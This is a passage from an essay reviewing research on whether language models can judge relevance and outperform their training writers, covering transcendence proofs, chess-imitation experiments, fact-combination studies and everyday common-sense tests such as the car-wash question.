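Jaeger and colleagues also compare their claim with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They ask why the world should be completely formalizable if mathematics isn't. This is an analogy, not a proof, and it doesn't favor people over machines, because they say that a universal theory of relevance is out of reach for "any limited being". Organisms get by with choices that are good enough, and a model wouldn't need a complete theory either to make better choices than the people who wrote its training text.

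Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with a very capable model, because they allow that algorithms can simulate or approximate relevance realization. The biologist Robert Rosen had claimed that living systems can't be computed, and other researchers later simulated his model of a cell in a standard formal language for computation. Jaeger and colleagues accept that result and write that "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is". Their thesis is therefore about what organisms are, and it sets no limit on how closely a program's answers could match an organism's choices. Jaeger (2023) had made a bolder prediction, that the present algorithmic approach to AI is extremely unlikely to get beyond mimicry, though mimicry that finds why a horse is lame might be enough for its owner.

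The point about whose goal is being pursued still stands. Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism's basic goal is to keep itself alive, while a machine's goal always comes from outside, even when reinforcement learning rewards it for success. They are, however, fascinated by the idea that people and the objects they use might form a larger system that acts for itself, as long as a living agent remains the ultimate source of its concerns. The person with the leftover soup fits this description, because they want lunch and a working microwave, and the model only has to track what follows from that.

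*Realize What Matters* (2026) turns Vervaeke's account of relevance into design principles for helping models reason over very large amounts of information. It keeps his claims that relevance depends on the task and emerges as the agent interacts with its environment. If this approach succeeded, it wouldn't refute Jaeger and colleagues, who expect useful approximations, but their thesis would matter less in practice.

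### What writers leave out

Another argument, which needs no theory of life or caring, is that a text records only some of the circumstances that determined what mattered when it was written. Writers also leave out what their readers can supply for themselves. Several situations may therefore fit the same text, and a model that has only the text can't tell which was real.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put a number on this loss. They use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab". The other builders understand because they can see the site and know the job. Let *M* be what a speaker means, *U* the words and *C* the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the words is then

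H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context. The second is the uncertainty that the context removes but the words alone do not.

Suppose that "Slab!", read on its own, could equally well mean "bring the slab", "lift the slab", "mind the slab" or "that one is a slab". Four equally likely meanings amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. A listener on the building site has no doubt which is meant, so the context supplies all 2 bits. Cheng and Cotterell prove an upper limit on how often any system can recover the right meaning from the words alone, which here is one time in four. The limit applies even to a perfect learner with infinite training text, because the missing information isn't in the words.

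The theorem is sound, but it applies to relevance less directly than it may seem to. "Context" here includes the earlier conversation, so a model that has read the preceding pages has part of it. The same limit applies to a person who sees only the word "Slab!". The theorem limits how well a reader can recover what the speaker *meant*, but a model can sometimes identify the fact that matters without knowing that. Cheng and Cotterell note that later training also adds information from outside the text, because people's ratings of answers carry information about whether communication succeeded.

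In *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026), Francesco Corielli argues that the answer depends on whether the text is a "sufficient statistic" for the circumstances behind it. This means that once a reader has the text, also knowing the circumstances would not help them predict the next word. Where this condition fails, even a perfect predictor of text can mislead.

A companion paper, Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, shows how with a very small example. A sequence of 0s and 1s comes from one of two hidden sources. One source strictly alternates, and the other tosses a fair coin. The predictor has seen 0, 1, 0, 1, which either source could produce, and gives a probability of 0.8 to the alternating one. Its probability that the next digit continues the pattern is then

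0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9

If the digits really come from the coin, the correct figure is 0.5. The predictor has reasoned correctly, but it is far too confident in this case.

Changing the temperature doesn't supply the missing fact. At a temperature of 2, the 0.9 becomes 0.75, which is closer to the truth if the source is the coin. But if the source alternates, the program now gives the wrong digit a quarter of the time instead of a tenth. Evidence from outside the text helps if it is reliable enough. If a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that the source is the coin, the probability of the alternating source falls from 80% to 31%. If the witness is right only 70% of the time, it falls to 63%, so the wrong source is still the more probable one. In general, the witness's reliability has to exceed the probability the predictor first gave the wrong source. The model must also have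 learned to treat such reports as evidence, and only a perfect witness reduces the wrong source's probability to zero.

The lame horse on the new rubber floor is a case like this. If the vet leaves the floor out of the notes, they look like the notes for any horse with a sore foot, and a good predictor will give a sore foot a high probability. That probability may be exactly right on average across all horses with notes like these. A person with only the notes could do no better, but the vet can by looking at the floor.

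*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) calls description an irreversible compression, and adds that a description doesn't show how much it has left out. This is a particular problem for relevance because readers won't ask for something they don't know is missing. The paper accepts that a model can be given the original records instead for small tasks, but says that a medium-sized company's computer network may have 10,000 to 100,000 machines and produce a million or more log-in records a day, too many for a model to read at once. A model that can run programs could search those records, but it would first have to decide what to search for.

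Some writers state what others take for granted, especially after something has gone wrong. A soup recipe doesn't mention that saucepans are metal, but somebody who put one in a microwave and saw sparks has probably complained about it, and the manufacturer has printed a warning. The omission argument is therefore strongest for facts that nobody has had a reason to state, and for local circumstances, such as the floor of one particular stable, that no other text could contain.

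### Oddities that have never mattered before

Even a complete record of the past might not show what will matter next. People notice many small anomalies, and nearly all of them turn out to be unimportant. A system can learn from the record which ones mattered before. But if the next important anomaly is of a kind that has never mattered, the system has no basis for choosing it.

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and management, make this argument in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) using the history of human flight. In the late nineteenth century, the evidence seemed to be against flying machines. Many inventors had failed, some had died, and scientists could explain why. The geologist Joseph LeConte observed that the heaviest flying birds weigh about fifty pounds, and concluded that a machine heavy enough to carry a person and an engine could never take off. Felin and Holweg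 argue that a system trained on the data and text of the time would have reached the sceptics' conclusion. The Wright brothers believed that flight was possible, although the evidence didn't favour it, and that belief led them to look for the facts they needed. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and experimented on each. In Felin and Holweg's view, a theory comes before the data because it determines which data are worth having.

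The record of the time was more mixed than this suggests. It also described the German engineer Otto Lilienthal's many successful glides, and Wilbur Wright began by writing to the Smithsonian Institution for things to read. A simulator can continue Lilienthal's writing as well as LeConte's, so it isn't limited to the majority view. But reading wasn't enough for the Wrights. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements on model wings. Wind tunnels had existed for thirty years, and a language model might well have suggested one, but it could not have obtained the measurements by predicting text. Flight is therefore a good example of why new problems need experiments, but weaker evidence that a system trained on text couldn't tell which experiments to do.

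Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman generalize the argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce a new use from the old ones. A screwdriver turns screws, but it also opens paint tins and wedges doors, and nobody could deduce those uses from the first. Each use depends on some other object and on what somebody wants. The paper extends the point to evolution, where each new step creates possibilities that didn't exist before. If the possibilities keep changing, nobody can start with a complete set and assign each one a probability.

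A language model doesn't need the complete list of uses that this argument rules out, because it can compose sentences that nobody has written. If asked how to stop a door from banging, it could suggest the screwdriver because the screwdriver is thin, stiff and close at hand. People also find such uses by guessing from an object's properties and then trying the guess, rather than by deducing them from old uses. The argument does show that a model's guess isn't guaranteed to work, which is also true of a person's guess.

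*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that models remain limited to their original training data and can't learn continuously from new symbols, which it calls the "prediction frame problem". That claim was already too strong in 2024 if it means a model can't use a new word, because a user could define one in the prompt. Current models can also look things up. However, what a model learns from a prompt doesn't normally change its stored knowledge, so somebody or something has to supply the new fact each time.

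### Learning how concerns pick out facts

These arguments are strongest if a model stores many past verdicts that a certain fact mattered in a certain situation. But a model may learn more generally how a concern determines which facts matter. It could then apply this to a concern and a situation that no writer had considered together.

The rubber floor shows how this might work. No vet has written about it, but footballers have written about artificial turf that grips a boot too well, so that the foot stays put while the body turns and the knee twists. Dancers have described floors that are too hard, and warehouse workers floors that are too smooth. A model that has learned how surfaces injure legs could raise the question of whether the new floor holds the horse's hoof in place when the horse turns. The concern for a sound horse would come from horse owners, and the knowledge of grip from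 footballers. A model can thus take a concern from people without being limited to their judgments.

Training somewhat favors learning a general rule, because there are far more combinations of concerns and situations than a model could store. Kulveit's point about cognitive economy suggests, though, that a model will learn the rule only where it improves enough predictions to justify the capacity it uses. A rule that covers footballers' knees probably does, but one that would help with only a handful of sentences may not.

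*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also offers some mathematical support. It assumes that hidden concepts generate the words of a text, and proves that, under certain conditions, a model that learns to predict the next word forms internal representations that approximate the logarithm of each concept's probability given the text. This holds even when the text doesn't uniquely determine the concepts. If a writer's worry about a horse is one of the concepts, a good predictor would represent how likely that worry is, even if no one had labelled it.

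The result makes the reply more plausible but does not establish it. The proof concerns an idealised process that generates text from separate, discrete concepts, and real writers may not work that way. It also does not answer the omission argument. A model with the right probability for each hidden concept can still be misled, as Corielli's predictor was despite having the right probability for each hidden source. And a model that represents a concern may still fail to apply it properly in a new case.

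A simulated agent's concerns may be able to pick out what is relevant even if the simulator has no concerns of its own. A generous novelist, for example, can write a miser who notices every coin. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculation gives a correct sum, and picking out a relevant fact seems more like the calculation. The advice "check the floor" is equally useful whether or not its source cares about horses. The simulated vet's concern for the horse only has to affect the next words as a real vet's concern would.

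The comparison with the novelist is imperfect, because the novelist has at least wanted money at some time. Real concerns also keep people looking, in addition to helping them select facts from a description. An owner who is losing money on a lame horse will keep searching after the first explanation fails, and will find out whether the treatment worked by seeing the horse the next day. A simulated vet's concern lasts only as long as the text makes it likely, and the vet doesn't find out that the horse is still lame unless somebody adds that to the text.

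Later training can supply some of this persistence. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for continuing until it finds the cause, and a model that acts as an agent receives the results of its actions. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the goal still isn't the model's own. Ishita's less demanding definition requires a system's errors to have consequences for its survival *or* its achievement of goals, but doesn't require the system to be alive. An agent that misreads a file and then can't finish its task arguably meets this definition, although Ishita holds that current language models lack such stakes. An agent could become better than people at finding what matters to them even if people still disagreed about whether anything matters to the agent.

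### What tests could show

The strict form of the argument from concern implies nothing about a model's answers, since a perfect mimic would have no more at stake than a poor one. A looser form implies that models should judge relevance well where people have shared the concern, and badly where nobody has had it. We could test this by inventing a hotel guest who falls ill at the sight of parallel lines and asking a model which rooms are unsuitable. A model that has learned how concerns determine which facts matter will mention the blinds, the radiator and the floorboards, while one that only repeats what hotel guests usually care about will talk about noise and the view.

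If the omission argument is right, models should fail most often on facts that writers take for granted, and should improve once someone states the fact or provides a photograph or a measurement. More text of the same kind should help much less. Models should also be confident when they are wrong, because a description that omits the deciding fact looks like an ordinary one. A fair comparison would give people and models the same notes. If the people still do better, they are using something from their experience that the model didn't learn from text.

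If the argument from novelty is right, a model's judgment should get worse as cases become less like its training text, and should be worst where the deciding fact is of a kind that has never decided a case before. To test this, researchers could train a model only on text from before a discovery and give it the anomalies that people had noticed by then, including the many that came to nothing. If they gave it only the important one, they would have made the relevance judgment themselves. They could also let the model request measurements. If it then found the answer, it had lacked only data, but if it kept requesting irrelevant ones, it would have the weakness that Felin and Holweg describe.

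## What a model gains from many writers: proofs and training experiments

A model can do better than the people who wrote its training text without using any new kind of fact, because those people make different mistakes and know different things. Researchers have proved when this can happen and tested these results by training models on text by writers whose ability they could measure or set.

### Averages and votes

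Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for the case in which a model scores higher on average than the best writer it learned from. Suppose there are *k* writers. In situation *x*, writer *i* gives answer *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*). Each answer earns a reward, such as 1 for naming the decisive fact and 0 for naming any other. If R(*f*ᵢ) is writer *i*'s average reward over a set of test situations and R(*m*) is the model's, the model transcends its writers when

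R(*m*) > the largest of R(*f*₁), …, R(*f*ₖ)

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor can't have a higher average score than the best writer at temperature 1 if every writer is equally likely to write about every situation. With unlimited text, such a predictor's probability for each answer is the average of the writers' probabilities. Its score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best writer's score. If three vets find the deciding fact in 50%, 60% and 70% of cases, the model finds it in 60%.

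The proof applies to text that contains only the writers' judgments. An accident report also contains what the investigators saw when they opened the carburettor, so a model that predicts such reports well may still name the cause correctly more often than an investigator could when both have only the opening pages.

Lowering the temperature makes a model give the most likely answer more often. Suppose many vets write reports on the same lame horse. Each names the decisive fact, a bruised sole, with probability 0.4, and each of three irrelevant facts with probability 0.2. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on their reports names the bruise 40% of the time, just as each vet does. At 0.5 the figure rises to 57%, and near 0 the model names the bruise almost every time. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, although the most common answer wins even without a majority. They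 prove that a model outscores its best writer at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most likely answer would outscore that writer.

A model can even avoid a single writer's random mistakes. For example, a vet might always know the right answer but, in 30% of reports, carelessly write down one of ten possible answers at random, including the right one. The right answer would then appear in 73% of reports and each wrong answer in only 3%. A model trained only on these reports would be right every time at a low temperature.

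Pooling writers can also help when each one usually gets the case wrong. Suppose the correct diagnosis is a bruise, but one vet blames the shoe with probability 0.6, another blames a tendon with probability 0.6, and both otherwise name the bruise. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.4 for the bruise and 0.3 each for the shoe and the tendon, so the most probable answer is now the correct one.

One well-informed writer can outweigh several who are guessing. If one vet in five knows the answer and the other four choose at random among ten facts, the right fact has a probability of 0.28 and each wrong one has 0.08. But a fairly mild prejudice shared by the guessers would be enough to put a wrong fact ahead. If each of the four named the shoe 40% of the time, the shoe would have a probability of 0.32 and the right fact about 0.25.

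### When writers make the same mistake

Suppose that each vet blames the shoe with probability 0.5, correctly names the bruise with probability 0.3, and splits the remaining 0.2 equally between two other facts. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 30% of the time, and no other temperature does noticeably better. At 0.5 it is right 25% of the time. Near 0, the setting that raised the success rate from 40% to 100% in the earlier example, it is never right. It also gives the same wrong answer every time, which might make that answer look more trustworthy. Everyday questions, such as the one about the saucepan, are a real case of a shared error.

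Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and shared errors using 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in others they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong ones combined.

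The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the errors in its training data were random, but only 48.8% when they followed a false rule. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, so the model did not really favor either kind of solution. When the models instead wrote out their most likely solution to new problems, the one trained on random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained on a false rule got 35.5%. Part of that gap may be an effect of voting, since, as Krestnikov points out, a correct solution can be the most likely one merely because the wrong ones are split among many alternatives.

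The 59% is also a little more than a perfect predictor would have given the correct solution. A real model can therefore improve slightly on its writers' average even at a temperature of 1, though smaller models showed no such preference in this test. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the result depended on whether the mistakes were predictable. These models gave the correct solution 54–57% of the probability when the mistakes were random, about 50% when they followed a single false rule, and 43–45% when a visible digit in the problem determined which mistake appeared. Even then, the correct solution was more likely than the particular wrong one in the text.

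Shared errors become much worse when they are also more common than the truth. When solutions following the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. It did somewhat less well against the correct solution, and Krestnikov can't yet explain why. These were small models learning artificial maths, so we can infer little about a commercial model from the percentages, but the experiment supports the theory's main warning, because prediction training didn't penalise most of these rules for being false.

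It is less clear that current models learn the majority opinion on what is relevant. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages 18 models picked out with 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes on 120 web documents. If a model had learned the readers' majority opinion, its choices should match a typical reader's better than another reader's would, because pooling removes individual quirks. No model matched readers' choices detectably better than another reader did. The models agreed with one another much more, with a median of 0.093 on the study's scale against a human benchmark of 0.040.

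The models may agree with each other because of something they share, such as similar training, rather than because of a consensus among people. But the readers highlighted for different reasons, so there may have been little shared judgment for a model to learn. A highlight also has no right answer, unlike a diagnosis. The result is a reason not to assume that a model selects what most people would consider important, but it doesn't show that the model's selection is worse.

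### Chess players without their blunders

Chess offers a cleaner test because it has reliable ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained the moves and result of each game, which the models processed one character at a time. It didn't include the board, the players' ratings or the rules. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

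At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Elsewhere the paper puts the first model nearer 1450. That is still a large gain, since under the usual rating formula a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score over 90%. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the 1000 model played against Stockfish. They used Stockfish to estimate how much lowering the temperature from 1 raised the model's chance of winning from each position. The average gain was 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions it was more than 5. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%.

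These figures fit how weak players play. They often make reasonable moves until they blunder at an important moment, but different players blunder differently. In one position from the paper, Black's rook stands between White's attack and Black's queen, and every rook move but one loses heavily. As the temperature falls, the model converges on that one move. Relevance judgments may be similar. Most facts in a case report may be easy to sort, so a vote would matter only in the few cases where an individual is likely to overlook something decisive.

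Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model gained nothing because its players were too alike. They say a 1000-rated player resembles a "noisy" 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. In common positions, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. This evidence is modest, because it compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. But it fits the theory, since the mistakes that remain as players improve may be the ones they share, such as failing to see a combination that is too deep for all of them.

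The unique positions also take the experiment slightly beyond the proof, which assumes that every writer has covered every situation. After about move 15, most positions in a game have never occurred before, so the model can't count votes from players who faced them and has to rely on their similarity to other positions. In a narrow sense, it judges well on cases no writer has faced. But these positions consist of familiar pieces in familiar patterns, so they are more like an ordinary new patient than the horse on the new rubber floor. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows only the removal of errors and is no evidence that a model can produce new solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

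Results from a newer chess model suggest that training on stronger players doesn't automatically raise the limit on a model's skill much. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a model of 210 million parameters on about 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. It always played the legal move it rated most likely, and scored 1837 against a weakened Stockfish. After further training on games between players rated at least 2200, a minimum 400 points higher, it scored 1890, a gain of about 50 points. That was the best result of any model in the project, which also included 14 imitations of individual top players.

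Badanin's scale isn't the Lichess scale, so these scores don't show whether the model surpassed its players. The design also prioritizes entertainment over strength. But Badanin cites another network of similar size that learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of human games and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without searching ahead. Even allowing for the different scales, learning from human moves seems to limit these imitation models more than the type of network does.

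### Choosing the right specialist

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its writers. Writers' errors can cancel out, as in a vote. The model can follow the right specialist for each question. It can also combine knowledge from several writers to answer a question that none of them could answer.

Following specialists can work even when most people share a misconception, provided they don't write about it much. Abreu and colleagues give a condition for two writers, *a* and *b*. Let *r* be a writer's chance of being right about a case, and let *g* be that writer's share of the text about such cases. For a model to transcend both writers at a temperature of 1, the following must be true:

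average of (*r*ₐ − *r*_b) × (*g*ₐ − *g*_b) > 0

In other words, whoever is better on a case should usually supply more of the text about it. Suppose one vet specialises in hooves and another in tendons, and half of the test cases belong to each field. Each vet is right 0.9 of the time in their own field and 0.3 in the other, for an average of 0.6. Each supplies 80% of the text in their own field. On hoof cases the model scores

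0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

and it scores the same on tendon cases. It beats both vets' averages, even at a temperature of 1, because the vets no longer write equally about every case. But a horse owner with a hoof problem should still prefer the hoof vet, who is right 0.9 of the time.

In this example the quantity in the condition is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A positive value is necessary for transcendence but doesn't guarantee it. If one vet were instead right 0.9 of the time in both fields, the other 0.3 of the time in both, and the better vet wrote 80% of everything, the quantity would still be 0.36 and the model would still score 0.78, but the better vet would average 0.9. Transcendence requires the model to outscore each vet separately. The condition adds those two requirements together, so the model can meet it by far outscoring one vet while scoring below the other.

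The result also depends on experts writing more than others about their own subjects. If each vet wrote only 20% of the text in their own field, the model would score 0.42, worse than either vet's average. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argues that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know. Cunningham conjectures that when people write confidently about everything, a model learns the average of their beliefs and does worse than each person on the questions that person understands. The most talkative people may be the least accurate on subjects such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, Cunningham suggests.

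Whether a lower temperature improves on 0.78 depends on why the vets make mistakes. If their errors are random lapses, the right fact is the most likely answer in every case, and the model will always name it. But the hoof vet may have fixed false beliefs about 10% of hoof cases. Those beliefs make up 80% of the text on such cases, so the model repeats them even when the tendon vet is right. It then scores 0.9, the same as the specialist. A model that follows specialists can therefore have a higher average score than every writer without beating the best writer on a given case. A simple vote has the same limit, because it can only pick a fact that somebody named.

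Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. They copied its structure from Wikidata, a public database, but made up the names so that no model could already know the facts. Artificial writers then produced paragraphs about the entities, each working from its own, partly wrong version of the facts.

To test this voting effect, the researchers gave each of 100 writers correct versions of only 20% of the facts, with independent random errors in the rest. A model trained on their paragraphs answered over 80% of questions correctly at a low temperature, but only near 20% at a temperature of 1. For a typical fact, about 20 writers gave the correct answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was more common than any single wrong answer.

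To test the choice of specialists, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each writer expertise in some of them. The writers knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. With enough writers who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the writers strayed less from those subjects. The researchers present this as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But they made each false fact by swapping in another entity of the same type, and they don't say that different writers received the same swap. If the swaps differed, the writers' errors were scattered, and a vote among the writers would have helped the model here too.

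*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess system with separate models for individual grandmasters and a mechanism for choosing among them. It played better than systems with the same mechanism, size and amount of training whose component models had learned from randomly shuffled games. Grouping games by player therefore improved play beyond what extra capacity alone provided, which suggests that information about who wrote what is valuable.

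*REALM* (2026) describes a method for training a language model on answers from people of unequal ability. The method estimates each person's reliability using only the answers and who gave each one. It treats each answer as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess. This assumption could cause errors when most people share a misconception, because the method would treat someone who correctly disagreed as if they were guessing.

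### Combining what different writers know

Both a vote and a choice of specialists require at least one writer to have the answer. Combining knowledge does not, so it is the only route of the three that could meet the standards of beating the best writer on a given case and being right on a case no writer has faced. Cunningham makes nearly the same distinction, writing that removing noise and drawing on specialists can make a model "strongly" superhuman, meaning that its average error is smaller than the best person's. To be "super-strong", a model must match or beat whoever is best on each question.

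Cunningham gives a small mathematical example that we can adapt to horses. Suppose vets score a horse's walk from 0 to 10. One vet has seen only horses on soft floors, and reports scores of 10 with shoes and 4 without. Another has seen only shod horses, and reports scores of 10 on soft floors and 6 on hard ones. Neither has any basis for predicting the score of an unshod horse on a hard floor. A model trained on both reports can infer that removing the shoes lowers the score by 6 points and the hard floor lowers it by 4, so it predicts a score of 0.

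The prediction is right only if the two effects add together. If going without shoes is harmless on hard floors, the model will be wrong, and neither report contains anything that would show the error. This matters for relevance because a fact often becomes decisive only in combination with another. For example, a worn fuel-cap seal is unimportant until it rains. The model needs to learn from other cases how such facts interact, which the example assumes it has already done.

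Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can combine facts known to different writers. Suppose one writer knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Only someone who knows both facts can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on paragraphs of single facts, along with up to 80,000 joined facts for which the same writer knew both parts. They then asked it questions that required joining one writer's fact to another's.

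The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the cross-field questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer of the right kind would have scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the joined facts made no difference. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact first raised accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues explain that this splits the problem into two questions, each of which some writer can answer.

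Their theory gave a reason to expect better results. A model could memorise every joined fact separately, or it could store the single facts and learn one general procedure for joining them. If training favours simpler solutions, the model should learn the procedure once the joined facts in the text outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which depends on how complex the procedure is. With 80,000 joined facts and 54,500 single ones, the procedure was the simpler solution unless it was more complex than 25,500 stored facts. Yet the model still failed on most cross-field questions, so either the procedure was very complex or training doesn't favour simplicity as strongly as the theory requires.

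Other work suggests that how a model learned facts affects whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o couldn't combine two newly taught, invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one of the two was real. Real facts appear in training text in many forms and contexts, which may make them easier for a model to use.

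Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that required combining facts they had already learned. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model that Google has since replaced, got 60%. On three-step questions, the scores were 3.9% and 34%. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

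Gemini 3 Pro's scores depended partly on letting it process the numbers from 1 to 300 before it answered. These numbers are unrelated to the question, but without them it scored only 46% on two-step questions. Greenblatt couldn't fully switch off Gemini's reasoning and acknowledges a small chance that the results are too high. Still, the improvement over GPT-4 is large, and current models normally reason in writing. So the weakness that Abreu and colleagues found in a small model is no longer a good reason to think that models can't combine facts from different writers.

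However, these questions remove much of the need to judge relevance. A question about the governor of the place where Glimmerhold died specifies which two facts to look up and in what order. When someone asks about a horse that went lame on a rubber floor, the model has to pick out a footballer's account of artificial turf from everything it has learned about floors, feet and sport, and combine it with a vet's knowledge of hooves, without being told to do so. An experiment closer to the frame problem would describe the horse and require the model to find both facts.

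### What lies outside the three routes

Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", and encourage others to study further routes to transcendence. Cunningham suggests two. One is that a model might make better assumptions than people do about how observations fit together, and so see a pattern they missed. Cunningham imagines training a model on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on June 16th, it may give the answer an astronomer of the time would have given. If it has to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may give the correct position, because the sentence reports an observation, not an opinion.

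The same method might help with relevance. A model asked for a vet's diagnosis may repeat a mistake that all vets make, but a model asked to continue the notes of a physical examination may predict what the vet would find. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had surpassed people this way. There is an older precedent in research going back to the 1950s, which found that simple statistical formulas fitted to data made better clinical judgments than experts when there were only a few clues to weigh.

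Cunningham's other suggestion relies on the fact that people can often recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one like it. A model that has learned to predict their ratings can search through many candidate texts for the one they would rate highest. Cunningham cites an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Choosing what to put in a summary requires judging what matters, so this is some evidence that a model can surpass writers by learning from readers. Cunningham cautions that the human writers may not have been trying to please the same raters.

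This approach could help with facts that are obvious once someone mentions them. The person with the soup forgot that the saucepan was metal, but would see at once that it mattered if reminded. A model could list many facts about the pan and use what it has learned about people's reactions to choose that one. If people wouldn't recognise the importance of the decisive fact even when they saw it, their reactions can't help the model find it, and the model would need to learn from what happens next.

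## Everyday tests of facts nobody mentions

A model should easily match the people it learned from on everyday questions, because almost everybody knows the facts involved. The only difficulty is thinking of the relevant one. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four language models that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

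Like the saucepan question, this one leaves out the fact that decides the answer. It also mentions the short distance, which seems to matter but doesn't.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger test by Opper, whose software connects to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose driving. Opper then asked each model ten more times, and only five chose driving every time, while 33 never did.

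Most of the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. A few came closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a model that advised, "Drive only if you're already in the car and it's unsafe to walk."

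Some right answers were based on the wrong fact. Two models from the search company Perplexity chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. One of the two, Sonar, gave the same argument in all ten of its later runs but recommended walking each time.

The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose driving. Wunderlich had expected a far higher figure. The respondents had two buttons and "no time to think", so some may have answered carelessly.

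OpenAI's GPT-5 chose driving in seven runs out of ten, which Wunderlich treats as about as reliable as the average person. But the human figure, 71.5%, is the share of people who were right on one try, and those people might be right every time, whereas GPT-5 changed its answer from one run to the next.

Most people chose driving, so a model that had learned the most common human answer to this question would have been right. The models' error more likely comes from text about other short trips, where walking is usually sensible, than from a mistake people share about this one. Voting wouldn't have removed the error, because 33 models gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

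### Right answers that come from caution

A model could also get the car wash question right by always recommending the more laborious option. Driving 50 metres is more laborious than walking because it means finding the keys and starting the car. Such a model would answer correctly without taking into account that the car has to be at the car wash, and it would also wrongly recommend driving 50 metres for a coffee.

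Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested for this habit by asking each question in two versions that differ in one fact, which should reverse the answer. For example, someone might ask whether to walk or drive to a shop two streets away to collect a sofa. The answer should be to drive, but it should change to walking if the sofa is replaced with a cushion. A model that recommends driving both times hasn't used the fact that sofas are heavy.

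Li and colleagues call the choice that the unmentioned fact requires, such as driving to collect the sofa, the constraint-heavy one. A model's selectivity is then

S = P(constrained choice when the fact applies) − P(same choice when it does not)

On CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions, GPT-5.4 made the constrained choice 91.6% of the time when the fact applied and 30.6% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, is 0.610. A model that always or never makes the constrained choice has a selectivity of 0.

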